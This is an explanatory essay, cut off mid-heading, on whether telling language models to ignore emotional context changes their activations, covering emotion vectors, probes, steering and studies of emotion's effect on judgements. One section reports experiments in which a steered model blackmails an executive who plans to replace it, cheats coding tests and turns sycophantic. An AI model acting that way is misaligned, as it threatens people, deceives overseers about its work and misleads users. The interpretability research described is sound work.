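# Whether telling a language model to ignore emotional context changes its internal representations

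## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and generates a continuation piece by piece. Companies now use these models as agents that answer customers, edit files and make decisions over many steps. Much of the text they receive is emotional. A user may be furious, a message may describe something frightening, or an earlier exchange may have set a gloomy tone. *Affective context* is emotional content that has no bearing on the task. Developers can tell a model to ignore it, usually in the system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation. This instruction might change the computation inside the model, or only the wording of its answer.

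*TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) opens with a complaint from a student who calls the teacher a jerk and the class garbage. The student has exam scores of 70 and 45 and a homework average of 90, with the final exam still to come. Each of the four components counts for a quarter of the grade, so to get 70 overall the student needs 4 × 70 − (70 + 45 + 90) = 75 on the final. A developer might add a system prompt telling the model to ignore the user's tone and answer only the mathematical question. The developer would have good reason to want this to work, because across the eighteen models tested in the paper, rewriting problems in an emotional tone without changing any quantities lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points.

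### Three meanings of "ignore"

An instruction to ignore the anger in a question could mean three things. The model could reply with just a number and show no sympathy or irritation, which is ignoring the anger in expression. It could give the same number it would have given to a calmly worded question, which is ignoring the anger in influence. Or it could have no internal record of the anger, which is ignoring it in representation. A model can do one of these without doing the others.

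A reply can be calm in tone and still wrong. If the insults disrupt the calculation and the model politely says that a 65 will do, the expression of emotion is gone but its influence remains. A reply can also be sympathetic and correct, as in "That sounds maddening; you need a 75." For an agent, the polite mistake is more dangerous, because a person reviewing its work sees composed wording and has no particular reason to check the decision itself.

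Representation and influence come apart as well. A court interpreter may notice that a witness is shouting and still translate the date correctly, and a model might likewise encode the anger in full and compute 75 from the figures alone. An instruction to ignore anger even seems to require some record of anger, since the model has to tell the complaint from the numbers before it can set the complaint aside. (That is an inference from what the task demands; nobody has to measure anything to make it.)

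Text can affect a model's answer only through the model's internal computation, so if the angry and calm versions of a question produced identical internal states, the answers would be identical too. But the two versions contain different words, so we shouldn't expect identical states. A researcher is more likely to find that one particular trace of anger has weakened, which would not guarantee an answer unaffected by the insults. The insults also make the question longer and add unusual vocabulary, which could disrupt the calculation for reasons unrelated to emotion. Dokme and colleagues controlled for this with unemotional paraphrases, which did not lower accuracy.

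A researcher can judge expression by reading the reply, and influence by comparing answers to matched emotional and neutral versions of the same question. Judging representation is harder because it requires examining the numbers inside the model.

### What happens inside a language model

Before a model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The system prompt, the insults and the exam scores all form one sequence. The model uses that sequence to compute a probability for every token that might come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats.

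Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the sequence through a stack of *layers*. Llama 3.1-8B, the small model that Dokme and colleagues trained to do their rewriting, has 32. Each layer performs the same kind of operation with its own weights, the numbers set by training. A prompt does not alter the weights, so an instruction to ignore emotion can change only the computation for that conversation.

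The model computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, at every layer and every token position. Researchers call this vector an *activation* or a hidden state, and in Llama 3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries. Directions in the space of all such vectors are often meaningful, while single entries seldom are. An *emotion vector* is a direction that represents an emotion such as fear or calm.

Each token position has a vector called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it rather than replacing it. Information about anger that an early layer adds can therefore remain available to a late layer, unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it.

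*Attention* is the operation that moves information from one position to another. The model computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. The better the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value flows into the current position. When the model works out the grade, attention may draw heavily on "45" and "90" and hardly at all on "jerk". In the models discussed here, a token never receives information from later text.

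Later text cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so software computes them once and stores them in the *KV cache*. The cache therefore contains entries for the angry complaint, which the model can use through attention when it processes any later token, including those in the reply.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. To build one for emotion, a researcher collects activations from texts with known emotions, trains the classifier to separate, say, the angry texts from the calm ones, and then applies it to new text. Researchers can also detect emotion by measuring how far an activation points along an emotion vector. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it in later computation.

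*Activation steering* intervenes where a probe only reads. While the model runs, the researcher adds a vector to its activations and observes the effect on the output:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction of the concept and α sets the strength. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steer along the dimensions of arousal, dominance and *valence*, which is how positive or negative an emotional state or text is. They scale the added vector to the length of h, because a shift of fixed size can garble the output in one task and have almost no effect in another. If steering towards anger changes the answer to the grade question, then that direction can affect the answer. A probe is still needed to find out whether an actual complaint ever pushes the activations that far.

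### Two findings about people

The psychologist James Gross makes a similar distinction for human emotion between reappraisal, in which a person changes the emotion itself by thinking about the situation differently, and suppression, in which the person changes only its outward expression. In an experiment published in 1998, Gross showed people a disgusting film. He asked one group to think about it in a way that would stop them feeling anything, and another to behave so that an onlooker could not tell they felt anything. Both groups showed less emotion than people who simply watched. Reappraisal also reduced the disgust people reported, whereas suppression did not, and it increased the body's stress response.

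A system prompt instructing the model to ignore the tone could produce something like either result, and a calm reply is consistent with both. The comparison with people is therefore a reason to examine the model's internal representations as well as its reply, but it gives no reason to think that a transformer regulates anything by the means people use.

Gross's distinction concerns emotion and its expression. For influence, the classic experiments are those that Schwarz and Clore (1983) reported in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*. In the first, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and then rated their satisfaction with life. They did so in a small, dark, soundproof room that an earlier researcher had used for hearing experiments on monkeys, as Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information*. The experimenters told some participants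 that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, gives the mean ratings, on a scale where 11 stands for "very satisfied":

| Event described | Room said to make people tense | No remark about the room | Room said to make people elated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 9.6 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
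| Sad | 8.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

Sad participants who could blame the room for their mood rated their lives almost as highly as a comparison group with no induced mood, whose mean was 8.9. Sad participants who heard nothing about the room rated their lives about three points lower. The mean was lower still, at 4.4, among those who felt bad in a room that was supposed to cheer them up. This further drop fits the theory but was not statistically significant. Happy participants gave similar ratings whatever they had heard about the room.

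In the second experiment, an interviewer who pretended to be calling from out of town phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked them to rate their lives. The interviewer opened some calls by casually asking, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" Rain lowered the ratings only when the interviewer had not drawn attention to the weather.

The effect on mood itself matters most for the question about models. The interview ended with a measure of current mood, and Schwarz (1989) reports in *Feelings as Information* that the remark about the weather changed neither the valence nor the intensity of that mood, but weakened its correlation with life satisfaction. People on rainy days felt as bad as before but stopped treating the feeling as evidence about their lives. The equivalent for the student's complaint is that the model still represents the anger, but the anger no longer influences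 the answer.

In these experiments, however, the interviewer only pointed to a cause of the participants' mood and did not tell them to ignore it. This is gentler than a direct order and may well work differently. People who discount a feeling can use other information if they have it, but Schwarz warns that those without it tend to adjust their judgement by guesswork and usually overshoot. An agent told to ignore distress would show the same fault if it refused more refunds to distressed customers than to calm ones, because distress would still be influencing its decisions, but in the opposite direction.

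Later work has cast doubt on the experiments' results. The experiments were small, with about nine people per condition in the first and fourteen in the second. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, reviews much larger data sets. The weather had practically no effect on life satisfaction in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, and no effect in an American sample of a million people, even on unseasonably sunny or cloudy days. Simonsohn also points out that the original effect was implausibly big. At 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, it exceeds the gap of about 1.5 between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. In 2017, Yap and colleagues published nine tests of the effect of mood on judgements of life satisfaction, and found much smaller effects than the 1983 experiments had.

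Simonsohn does not conclude that the theory is wrong. The large surveys never measured mood, and Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about the misattribution of mood and used the weather only as a means of studying it. This objection is fair against the surveys but weaker against Yap and colleagues, because if mood barely affects the judgement, a remark about the weather has little influence to remove. The 1983 result is best taken as a clear description of something that could happen, in people or in models, and as weak evidence that it usually does. Papers on language models sometimes describe the result incorrectly. For example, Sun and colleagues cite it as showing that positive emotion enhances creative thinking, which neither of the 1983 experiments measured.

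### Representation is not feeling

The participants in those studies reported moods that they felt, but finding anger in a model's activations does not show that the model feels angry. A model represents anger if its activations differ in some systematic way between angry and calm text. Much simpler programs also meet that standard, and it would be strange to call them angry. For example, Dokme and colleagues use a small classifier that sorts text into seven emotion categories. It represents each text internally as a list of one hundred numbers, and the lists for angry problems are close to one another and apart from those for fearful problems.

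The field's vocabulary can obscure this. Sun and colleagues write that a model "maintains an internal emotional state", by which they mean a set of three coordinates, for valence, arousal and dominance. Whether any language model feels anything remains an open question, but a researcher doesn't need to answer it to run the student's complaint with and without the instruction, compare the activations, and check whether the model still arrives at 75.

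## How emotional content is represented inside a language model

To compare a model's activations with and without an instruction to ignore anger, researchers need a way to find the representation of anger among thousands of numbers. The most detailed published attempt so far is from Anthropic, Claude's developer. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked which texts activate them, and used them to change the model's behaviour.

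### Building an emotion vector

For each emotion word on a list from "afraid" to "worthless", the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write twelve one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or an eviction notice. This produced 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in total. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances. In one of the "desperate" stories, a freelancer whose rent cheque has bounced takes his games console to a pawn shop.

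The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. They averaged each story's activations over all token positions from the 50th onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then. They then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion e to get a mean activation, μₑ. Much of this mean is unrelated to e, since every story is prose about a person in some situation, so they subtracted μ̄, the average of the means for all 171 emotions.

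Other irrelevant differences can survive this subtraction. To reduce them, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, such as a person asking a factual question and an assistant answering without pleasantries. They computed the principal components of these activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept enough of the leading ones to account for half of the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those directions. The whole procedure is

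vₑ = (I − UUᵀ)(μₑ − μ̄)

The columns of U are the neutral components and I is the identity matrix, so multiplying a vector by I − UUᵀ removes the part of it that lies along those components. The researchers get a reading for an emotion at a token by projecting the activation there onto vₑ. Most of their readings come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

Because of the subtraction, each emotion vector captures how stories about that emotion differ from the average emotional story, rather than from neutral text. If an instruction lowered the anger reading on the student's complaint, the complaint might now register as neutral or as sad.

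### What activates the vectors

To test the vectors on text unlike the stories, the researchers wrote twelve messages to an assistant, each suggesting an emotion without naming it. They measured the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. A parent's message about a daughter's first steps raised the reading for the "happy" vector, and a message from someone with an intruder at the door and a phone running out of battery raised the reading for "afraid".

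A detector of cheerful or alarming words could also pass that test, so the researchers wrote prompts in which only a number changes, such as the dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) a user has taken for back pain. The readings shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous. In another version, the user says they feel great after taking the drug and asks for more. The early layers showed no clear difference between doses of 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was higher for the 8,000 mg dose, with the largest difference at the colon before the reply.

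The user in that example is cheerful, so the "terrified" reading reflects the danger of the situation, not the mood of the message. Emotion vectors therefore respond to more than affective context, which is by definition irrelevant to the task. An instruction that weakened all of them could make the model worse at recognizing the danger of an overdose, as well as less responsive to insults.

Early and late layers also process negation differently. When a user mentions not feeling an emotion, early layers respond to the emotion word almost as they would if the user did feel it, and this response falls to near zero only in later layers. An instruction to ignore anger also contains an emotion word, so a probe on an early layer might detect more anger in the prompt with the instruction than in the prompt without it.

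### Whether the model uses them

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers also steered with them. They listed 64 activities, ranging from correcting misinformation to helping someone defraud the elderly, and had the model choose between them in pairs. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, a rating based on wins and losses as in chess. The scores ran from 521 to 2,885. Activities that raised the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that raised "hostile" tended to score low (r = −0.74).

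They then added emotion vectors to the activations on the words describing half of the activities and had the model choose again. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, while steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with the strength of its correlation with preference before steering.

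This is good evidence that the directions affect choices, but weaker evidence that they work like a mood. The steering strength was 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as a typical residual stream vector at that layer. When the researchers asked the steered model to describe the activities, it called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity" under "blissful" steering at a strength of 0.3. At 0.5, its description no longer mentioned fraud. So some of the shift in scores may come from the model losing track of the options.

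Experiments on the model's conduct as an agent used a tenth of that strength or less in most of the reported comparisons, and they are more persuasive. In one scenario, the model runs a company's email and learns both that an executive is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. The researchers counted how often it resorted to blackmail. (They used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released one recognised the scenario as a test too readily ever to blackmail.) In another experiment, the model had to write code that would pass tests no honest solution could pass, and the researchers counted how often it cheated, which is known as reward hacking. At a strength of 0.05, the rates for the blackmail scenario and for one of the coding tasks, summing a list of numbers, were as follows:

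| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven coding tasks, increasing the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. The same increase for the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

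Steering the model towards "desperate" on the list-summing task influenced its behaviour but left no visible sign of desperation in its working. The model reasoned in an even tone, then cheated by writing code that checked ten numbers and guessed the rest. Steering it away from "calm" produced both cheating and outbursts in capital letters.

Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and steering away from these emotions made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model disagreed politely. When steered towards "loving" at a strength of +0.1, it advised the user to paint hopeful scenes instead of fearing the gift. These results suggest that the calmest agent is not necessarily the safest. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both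 reduced blackmail, so valence alone does not explain the results.

Ordinary text may not push the activations as far as steering does, so Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for the effect without steering. They wrote six variants of the blackmail prompt and ran each fifty times. Variants with higher "desperate" readings before the reply tended to produce more blackmail. But six prompts is a small sample, and prompts that differ in how desperate they seem also differ in what is at stake.

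### A local signal that later tokens can retrieve

Emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the text at a given token and to what is likely to follow. They do not maintain a mood throughout a conversation, whereas the sad participants in Schwarz and Clore's first experiment were still sad when they went from describing an event to rating their lives.

The researchers showed this with eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would convey. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11). The readings at the colon predicted the reply's emotional content better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). For the student who calls the teacher a jerk, we would expect a high anger reading on the insults and a different profile at the colon, where the model is already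 preparing an answer.

Emotion from earlier in a text can still affect how the model represents later text. In another test, a user says that their marriage has been going either really well or really badly, and then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the early layers, the party description looks much the same in both versions. In the late layers, the "happy" reading differs between them. The difference peaks at the word "throwing", near the start of the description, persists at a low level through the rest of it, and is pronounced again at the colon before the reply. An emotion's vector can also rise again after fading. When a text describes two people in different emotional states and later refers back to one of them as "her", the vector for her emotion rises again and the other person's stays low.

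Attention lets the model retrieve the anger from the complaint when it processes a later token, so the model does not need to carry the anger forward at every position. Sofroniew and colleagues contrast this with the brain, which has to maintain a state through ongoing activity.

They also searched directly for a lasting mood by training a classifier to recover a character's emotion from the activations. They generated dialogues and stories in which the character has a stated emotion but may hide it, talk about something neutral, or write about someone else's feelings. With fifteen emotions, guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. The classifier was right 71% to 83% of the time in four of the five conditions, and 39% of the time when the character was chatting about a neutral topic. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion, which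 suggests that it had learned quirks of the generated text. The researchers conclude that any lasting emotional state is either nonlinear, so this kind of classifier can't detect it, or implicit in the stored keys and values. The second possibility makes experiments that inject valence into the KV cache especially relevant.

A low anger reading at one late token is therefore poor evidence that an instruction has removed the anger, because the complaint is still in the context and the model could use it a few words later when working out the grade. A convincing test would measure anger at many positions, including those where the model determines the grade.

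### Whose emotion the model represents

A user can be angry when the assistant is not. To separate the two speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly assigned emotion. They then built four sets of vectors, one for each speaker's emotions on each speaker's turns.

The vectors for a speaker's own emotion during that speaker's turn were nearly the same for the human and the assistant, and so were the vectors for the other party's emotion. But the "present speaker" and "other speaker" vectors were almost at right angles, so a reading on one gives little information about the other. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model seems to represent who is speaking and who is listening, and the researchers found no set of emotion vectors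 reserved for the assistant.

The vectors built from stories resemble the "present speaker" set. While the model processes the insults in the student's complaint, the student is the present speaker, so an anger probe built from stories should respond. When the model writes its reply, the student becomes the other speaker, and the same probe could read low while the model still represents the student's anger along a different direction. A researcher who used only this probe might attribute to the instruction a change that happens in every conversation.

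The "other speaker" vectors also seem to encode a reaction to the emotion. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". When the researchers steered with the "other speaker is angry" vector after a plain greeting, the model apologised for an inconvenience nobody had mentioned. The similarities are modest (about 0.35, where identical directions score 1), and much of the steered text was barely coherent. Still, these results suggest one way a user's anger could affect a decision without making the model's own words angry. The anger could make the reply more submissive, and a submissive agent might grant a refund that it should refuse.

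The model represents an emotion differently when the speaker conceals it. The researchers generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another. In one, an employee who has missed a promotion is desperate about medical bills but talks calmly to a colleague. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each concealed emotion, and the resulting vectors had little in common with the story-based vectors for the same emotions. They call these *emotion deflection* vectors because they respond when the context implies an emotion that the speaker does not express, as when someone says "it's okay" in circumstances that would make most people angry.

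The deflection vector for anger was active in the assistant's replies when users insulted it, while the ordinary anger vector was not. The deflection vector was also active in the blackmail scenario as the model wrote its politely threatening email. The researchers conclude that the deflection vectors represent the act of deflecting an emotion, and the steering results count against interpreting this activity as hidden anger. When the researchers steered a frightened character towards the fear deflection vector, the character said "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." Steering with the deflection vectors also had little or no effect on the rate of blackmail, though hidden anger or desperation might be expected to raise it. The researchers could not explain why the same vectors respond to some strongly positive messages.

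An instruction to stay neutral could plausibly activate a deflection vector, because it requires calm words in an angry context. The blackmail results give some reason to think this would not be harmful. A probe reading does not show whether the model is ready to put the emotion into words, which is the property that defines the contents of the J-space.

### What other models have in common

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot inspect its activations and have repeated parts of the work on models with public weights. The most reliable result is that valence is the main axis along which emotion vectors differ. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first principal component of the 171 vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, both small models. *Replicating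 the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports 0.72 for a base model, which lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Arousal, the intensity of an emotion, has replicated less well. The base model matched human ratings of arousal only in its late layers and only with the full set of 171 emotions, and this was not counted as a success in the replication. In *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, the second axis separated stubborn and vengeful emotions from peaceful ones, rather than strong emotions from weak ones.

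Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested whether the same directions apply to different kinds of text. They took neutral sentences that a model had rewritten in various emotional tones, averaged the activations over each sentence, and extracted the main directions of variation. Because the sentences differed mostly in emotion, these directions should capture emotion. They then compared these directions with those from eight collections of human-written text, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, the direction for each emotion was similar in the synthetic and the human text, with average cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.94.

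Reichman and colleagues describe this as a universal emotional subspace, but their other measurements support only a weaker description. Probes working within the subspace correctly identified the emotion of human-written text 39% to 47% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable. In the assistant version of OLMo 2, about half of the layers badly distorted the distances between emotions. The researchers therefore limit their claim to the directions and do not extend it to the exact shape of the space.

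They also trained a small network to shift the emotion that a model perceives in a text while keeping the rest of its internal state as similar as possible. In Llama 3.1, this raised the share of English texts that the model labelled with the target emotion from 9% to 83%. A model's reading of emotion is therefore partly separable from its reading of content, which is necessary for an instruction to ignore emotion to work. The separation is imperfect. In one published example, the writer of a tweet says they did not feel impatient in a queue, but in the version steered towards anger, they struggle to contain their frustration.

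Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier could distinguish them using a model's activations. The resulting map was roughly V-shaped, with neutral text at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other, much like maps psychologists draw from human ratings. The match with human ratings was statistically significant in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. The map was slightly curved, so straight directions capture it well but not completely.

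In that study, the models were told to classify the emotion in each text, which is close to the opposite of telling them to ignore it. The map is also based only on texts that the models classified correctly, about 19% of them for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. An obvious next experiment would be to build the map with the same method while telling the models to ignore the emotion.

### Where valence acts

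The evidence mostly suggests that emotion is spread across many layers and neurons, rather than confined to one layer or a few neurons where an instruction could conceivably switch it off. In *Gemotions*, valence is the main axis at all eleven layers tested, from 8% to 92% of the model's depth. Reichman and colleagues found that, on average, three quarters of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1-8B could distinguish a given basic emotion from the others.

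These measurements show where the information is present, but the model may use it in fewer places. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, looked for those places with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. One run processes an emotional sentence, such as "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today," and the other processes a neutral sentence about receiving an email from the programme. Venkatesh replaced the neutral run's activations at one layer with those from the emotional run, and measured how far this moved the model's next-word prediction towards words like "congratulations" or towards words like "noted" and "sorry".

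In three small models from the Llama and Qwen families, bad news had its largest effect at 14–27% of the model's depth and good news at 53–66%. To check that the topic alone did not explain the results, Venkatesh compared good and bad news about the same event. In 69–85% of the pairs, the good news raised the prediction and the bad news lowered it.

Venkatesh mentions that the early peak may occur because words like "rejected" are easy to recognise without much context. This seems likely, and it would mean that the early layers detect a bad outcome more than they process an emotion. The score also has a weakness, because most of the words it counts as negative, such as "okay" and "fine", are merely bland. The exact depths also depend on which tokens the experimenter patches. Copying the activations at every token of any layer would reproduce the emotional run from that layer on.

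The steering results support the finding only for good news. Adding the good-news direction made the predictions more positive for at least 92% of neutral sentences in each model. Adding the bad-news direction had a weak effect in the Qwen models and the opposite of the expected effect in Llama. The early layers are therefore a reasonable place to look for a response to bad news, but the results don't establish a mechanism there that an instruction could use to control that response.

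There is even less evidence about behaviour from open models. *Gemotions* repeated the blackmail experiment with 100 trials per condition. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% with added desperation and 82% with added calm. These differences are in the expected direction, but chance could easily produce them. These studies show strong effects of desperation and calm on an agent's behaviour only in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

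### Text features or the agent's own state

One objection to all of this work is that emotion vectors only represent features of text. Human writing contains many regularities about emotion, and a model has to learn them to predict text well. On this view, an active "desperate" vector means that the model has recognised a desperate situation, much as it might recognise a legal one, and is not evidence about the agent's own state.

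The base-model replication gives the objection some direct support. Except for arousal, much of the geometry of the emotion vectors was already present in the model's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before any layer has processed the context. Part of the apparent organisation of the emotional space therefore comes from similarity between word meanings. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this kind of result and use the geometry only to check that their vectors are sensible.

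Steering with emotion vectors changes a model's behaviour, which is usually cited as evidence that the vectors are more than passive labels. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that this effect does not show that the emotion belongs to the agent. A language model produces its behaviour by predicting text, so a feature of text that it uses for prediction also affects its behaviour. If desperate characters in stories tend to cheat, a model that represents its own character as desperate will tend to write code that cheats. Zare argues that evidence of an agent's own emotion would have to track the system's history and circumstances in a way that concepts learned from human writing could not fully explain.

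During a long coding session, the "desperate" vector rose when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had tasks left. In the reward hacking experiment, it rose with each failed test and fell once the cheating solution passed. The token count and test results were facts about Claude's own situation, but they also appeared in the text it was processing, so a story about a programmer running out of time might well produce the same readings. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions? (2026)* compares these representations with biological emotions, which reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. The representations in Claude modulate output without a comparable reorganisation.

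Sofroniew and colleagues accept much of this. They think the model learned its emotion vectors to predict how characters behave, and that it applies them to the assistant as one more character. They add that because the model does its work by playing that character, anything that affects the character also affects the work.

Even if the objection is correct, it doesn't affect the narrower question of whether an agent's decisions change, because a text feature that makes an agent cheat on a test does as much damage as a mood would. The objection matters more for deciding what counts as a successful instruction. If the anger vector is part of how the model understands the student's complaint, a model with no trace of it may have understood the message less well. It would then be better for the model to register the insults and still answer 75.

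## How emotional context changes judgements and decisions

An instruction to ignore emotion can help only if emotion would otherwise change the model's answers. In studies published in 2026 that compared answers with and without emotional text, the difference ranged from undetectable to more than a point on a seven-point scale.

### Moral judgements

The effect is largest when a model judges how acceptable an action is. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) uses 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, selected because there was no broad agreement about the answer. For each situation, GPT-5.1 picked a positive and a negative emotion from a list of twelve and wrote a version of the text for each, adding the emotion in a short phrase. For example, a parent cuts off a teenage daughter's internet access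 "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in the other. Seven models then rated the original and both emotional versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

The second dataset contains 1,008 claims about what the speaker deserves, in groups of four that differ only in the reason given. Expecting a boyfriend to take the speaker to dinner is reasonable on their anniversary, but not because his brother has died. Each group has two reasonable and two unreasonable claims, so Saim and Jiang could check whether emotion blurs a distinction that the model otherwise makes. They computed the gap

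G = s̄₁ − s̄₀

where s̄₁ is the mean rating of the reasonable claims and s̄₀ is the mean rating of the unreasonable ones. If the means are 5.5 and 3.0, the gap is 2.5. If a negative emotion moves them to 4.0 and 4.5, the gap becomes −0.5, and the model now rates the unreasonable claims higher. The table gives the average shifts for the Reddit situations and the share of groups of claims in which the order reversed:

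| Model | Shift, positive emotion | Shift, negative emotion | Order reversed, positive | Order reversed, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

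Positive emotions raised six models' ratings of how acceptable an action was, and negative emotions lowered five models' ratings. There were two exceptions: remorse, a negative emotion, tended to raise ratings, and relief, a positive one, often lowered them. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse reads as an admission of wrongdoing, which invites forgiveness, while relief implies that the narrator expected trouble. When they left out both emotions, the shift from negative emotions for Qwen3-30B changed from +0.15 to −0.38. Emotions therefore seem to affect the ratings partly through what they imply about the narrator.

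The emotion may not be irrelevant here. One of the phrases used to insert an emotion was "Out of [emotion]", which makes the emotion a motive, and most people would think it matters morally whether someone acts out of compassion or disgust.

The method probably also inflates the shifts. The rating prompt told the models to consider how much acceptability changes when emotions are added, which encourages them to change their ratings. The study also had no version with a neutral phrase of similar length, so some reversals may come from the rewording alone. Saim and Jiang also report that emotion narrowed the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims in 18% to 58% of groups. This is weak evidence of harm, since random variation in the ratings would narrow about half of the gaps that changed at all.

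Four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions. Their mean rating rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with a positive emotion and to 4.07 with a negative one, and only one of the four showed the models' usual pattern. Saim and Jiang conclude that the models have a bias that people lack. But four annotators are very few, and negative emotions changed their individual averages by amounts ranging from −0.26 to +0.85. All four became more lenient in response to remorse, as the models did.

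In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added vivid descriptions of victims' suffering, such as terrified screams, to dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would prevent harm. In a survey of 132 people, these descriptions made the average respondent about 10 percentage points more likely to break the rule. They also tested 22 models with this and two other kinds of added context, and most of the shifts were between 5 and 15 points in the same direction. But the models' answers often shifted on different dilemmas from people's. For the emotional versions, the correlation between human and model shifts was 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly negative for Llama 3.1-70B.

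### Emotional remarks before a question

A remark about the user's mood has much less effect on questions with a correct answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed one short emotional sentence before questions from six standard tests covering school mathematics, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and a mixture of hard reasoning problems. GPT-4o wrote the sentences to express happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise without changing the question. One sentence expressing fear was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!"

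Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On the mathematics test, no emotion changed the accuracy of the three main models (Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2) by more than half a percentage point from baselines of about 94% to 95%. A fourth model, GPT-OSS, had its largest drop, 1.8 points, with anger. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the problem made little difference.

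Accuracy fell further, by 1.3 to 7.8 points, when Zhao and colleagues paraphrased the problem itself for each emotion. They attribute the loss to paraphrasing, but report no neutral paraphrase for comparison. Since neutral paraphrases did no harm in Dokme and colleagues' tests, the emotional wording probably contributes here too. If so, emotional wording does more harm in the problem itself than in a separate sentence, which a model can more easily ignore.

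On medical questions, intensifying any of the emotions, such as changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry", made little additional difference. Sentences written by four graduate students had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o, but that comparison used one model and only 219 questions, too few to detect a difference of a point or two.

The social questions were the main exception. Accuracy varied more there, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. An average change near zero can therefore result from gains and losses that cancel out. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to choose an emotional sentence for each question. On five tests, its choices matched or beat the average result of using a single emotion throughout. They take this as evidence that different questions benefit from different emotions, but a network that had only learned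 which emotion works best on each test would also beat the average.

### A gambling game over many rounds

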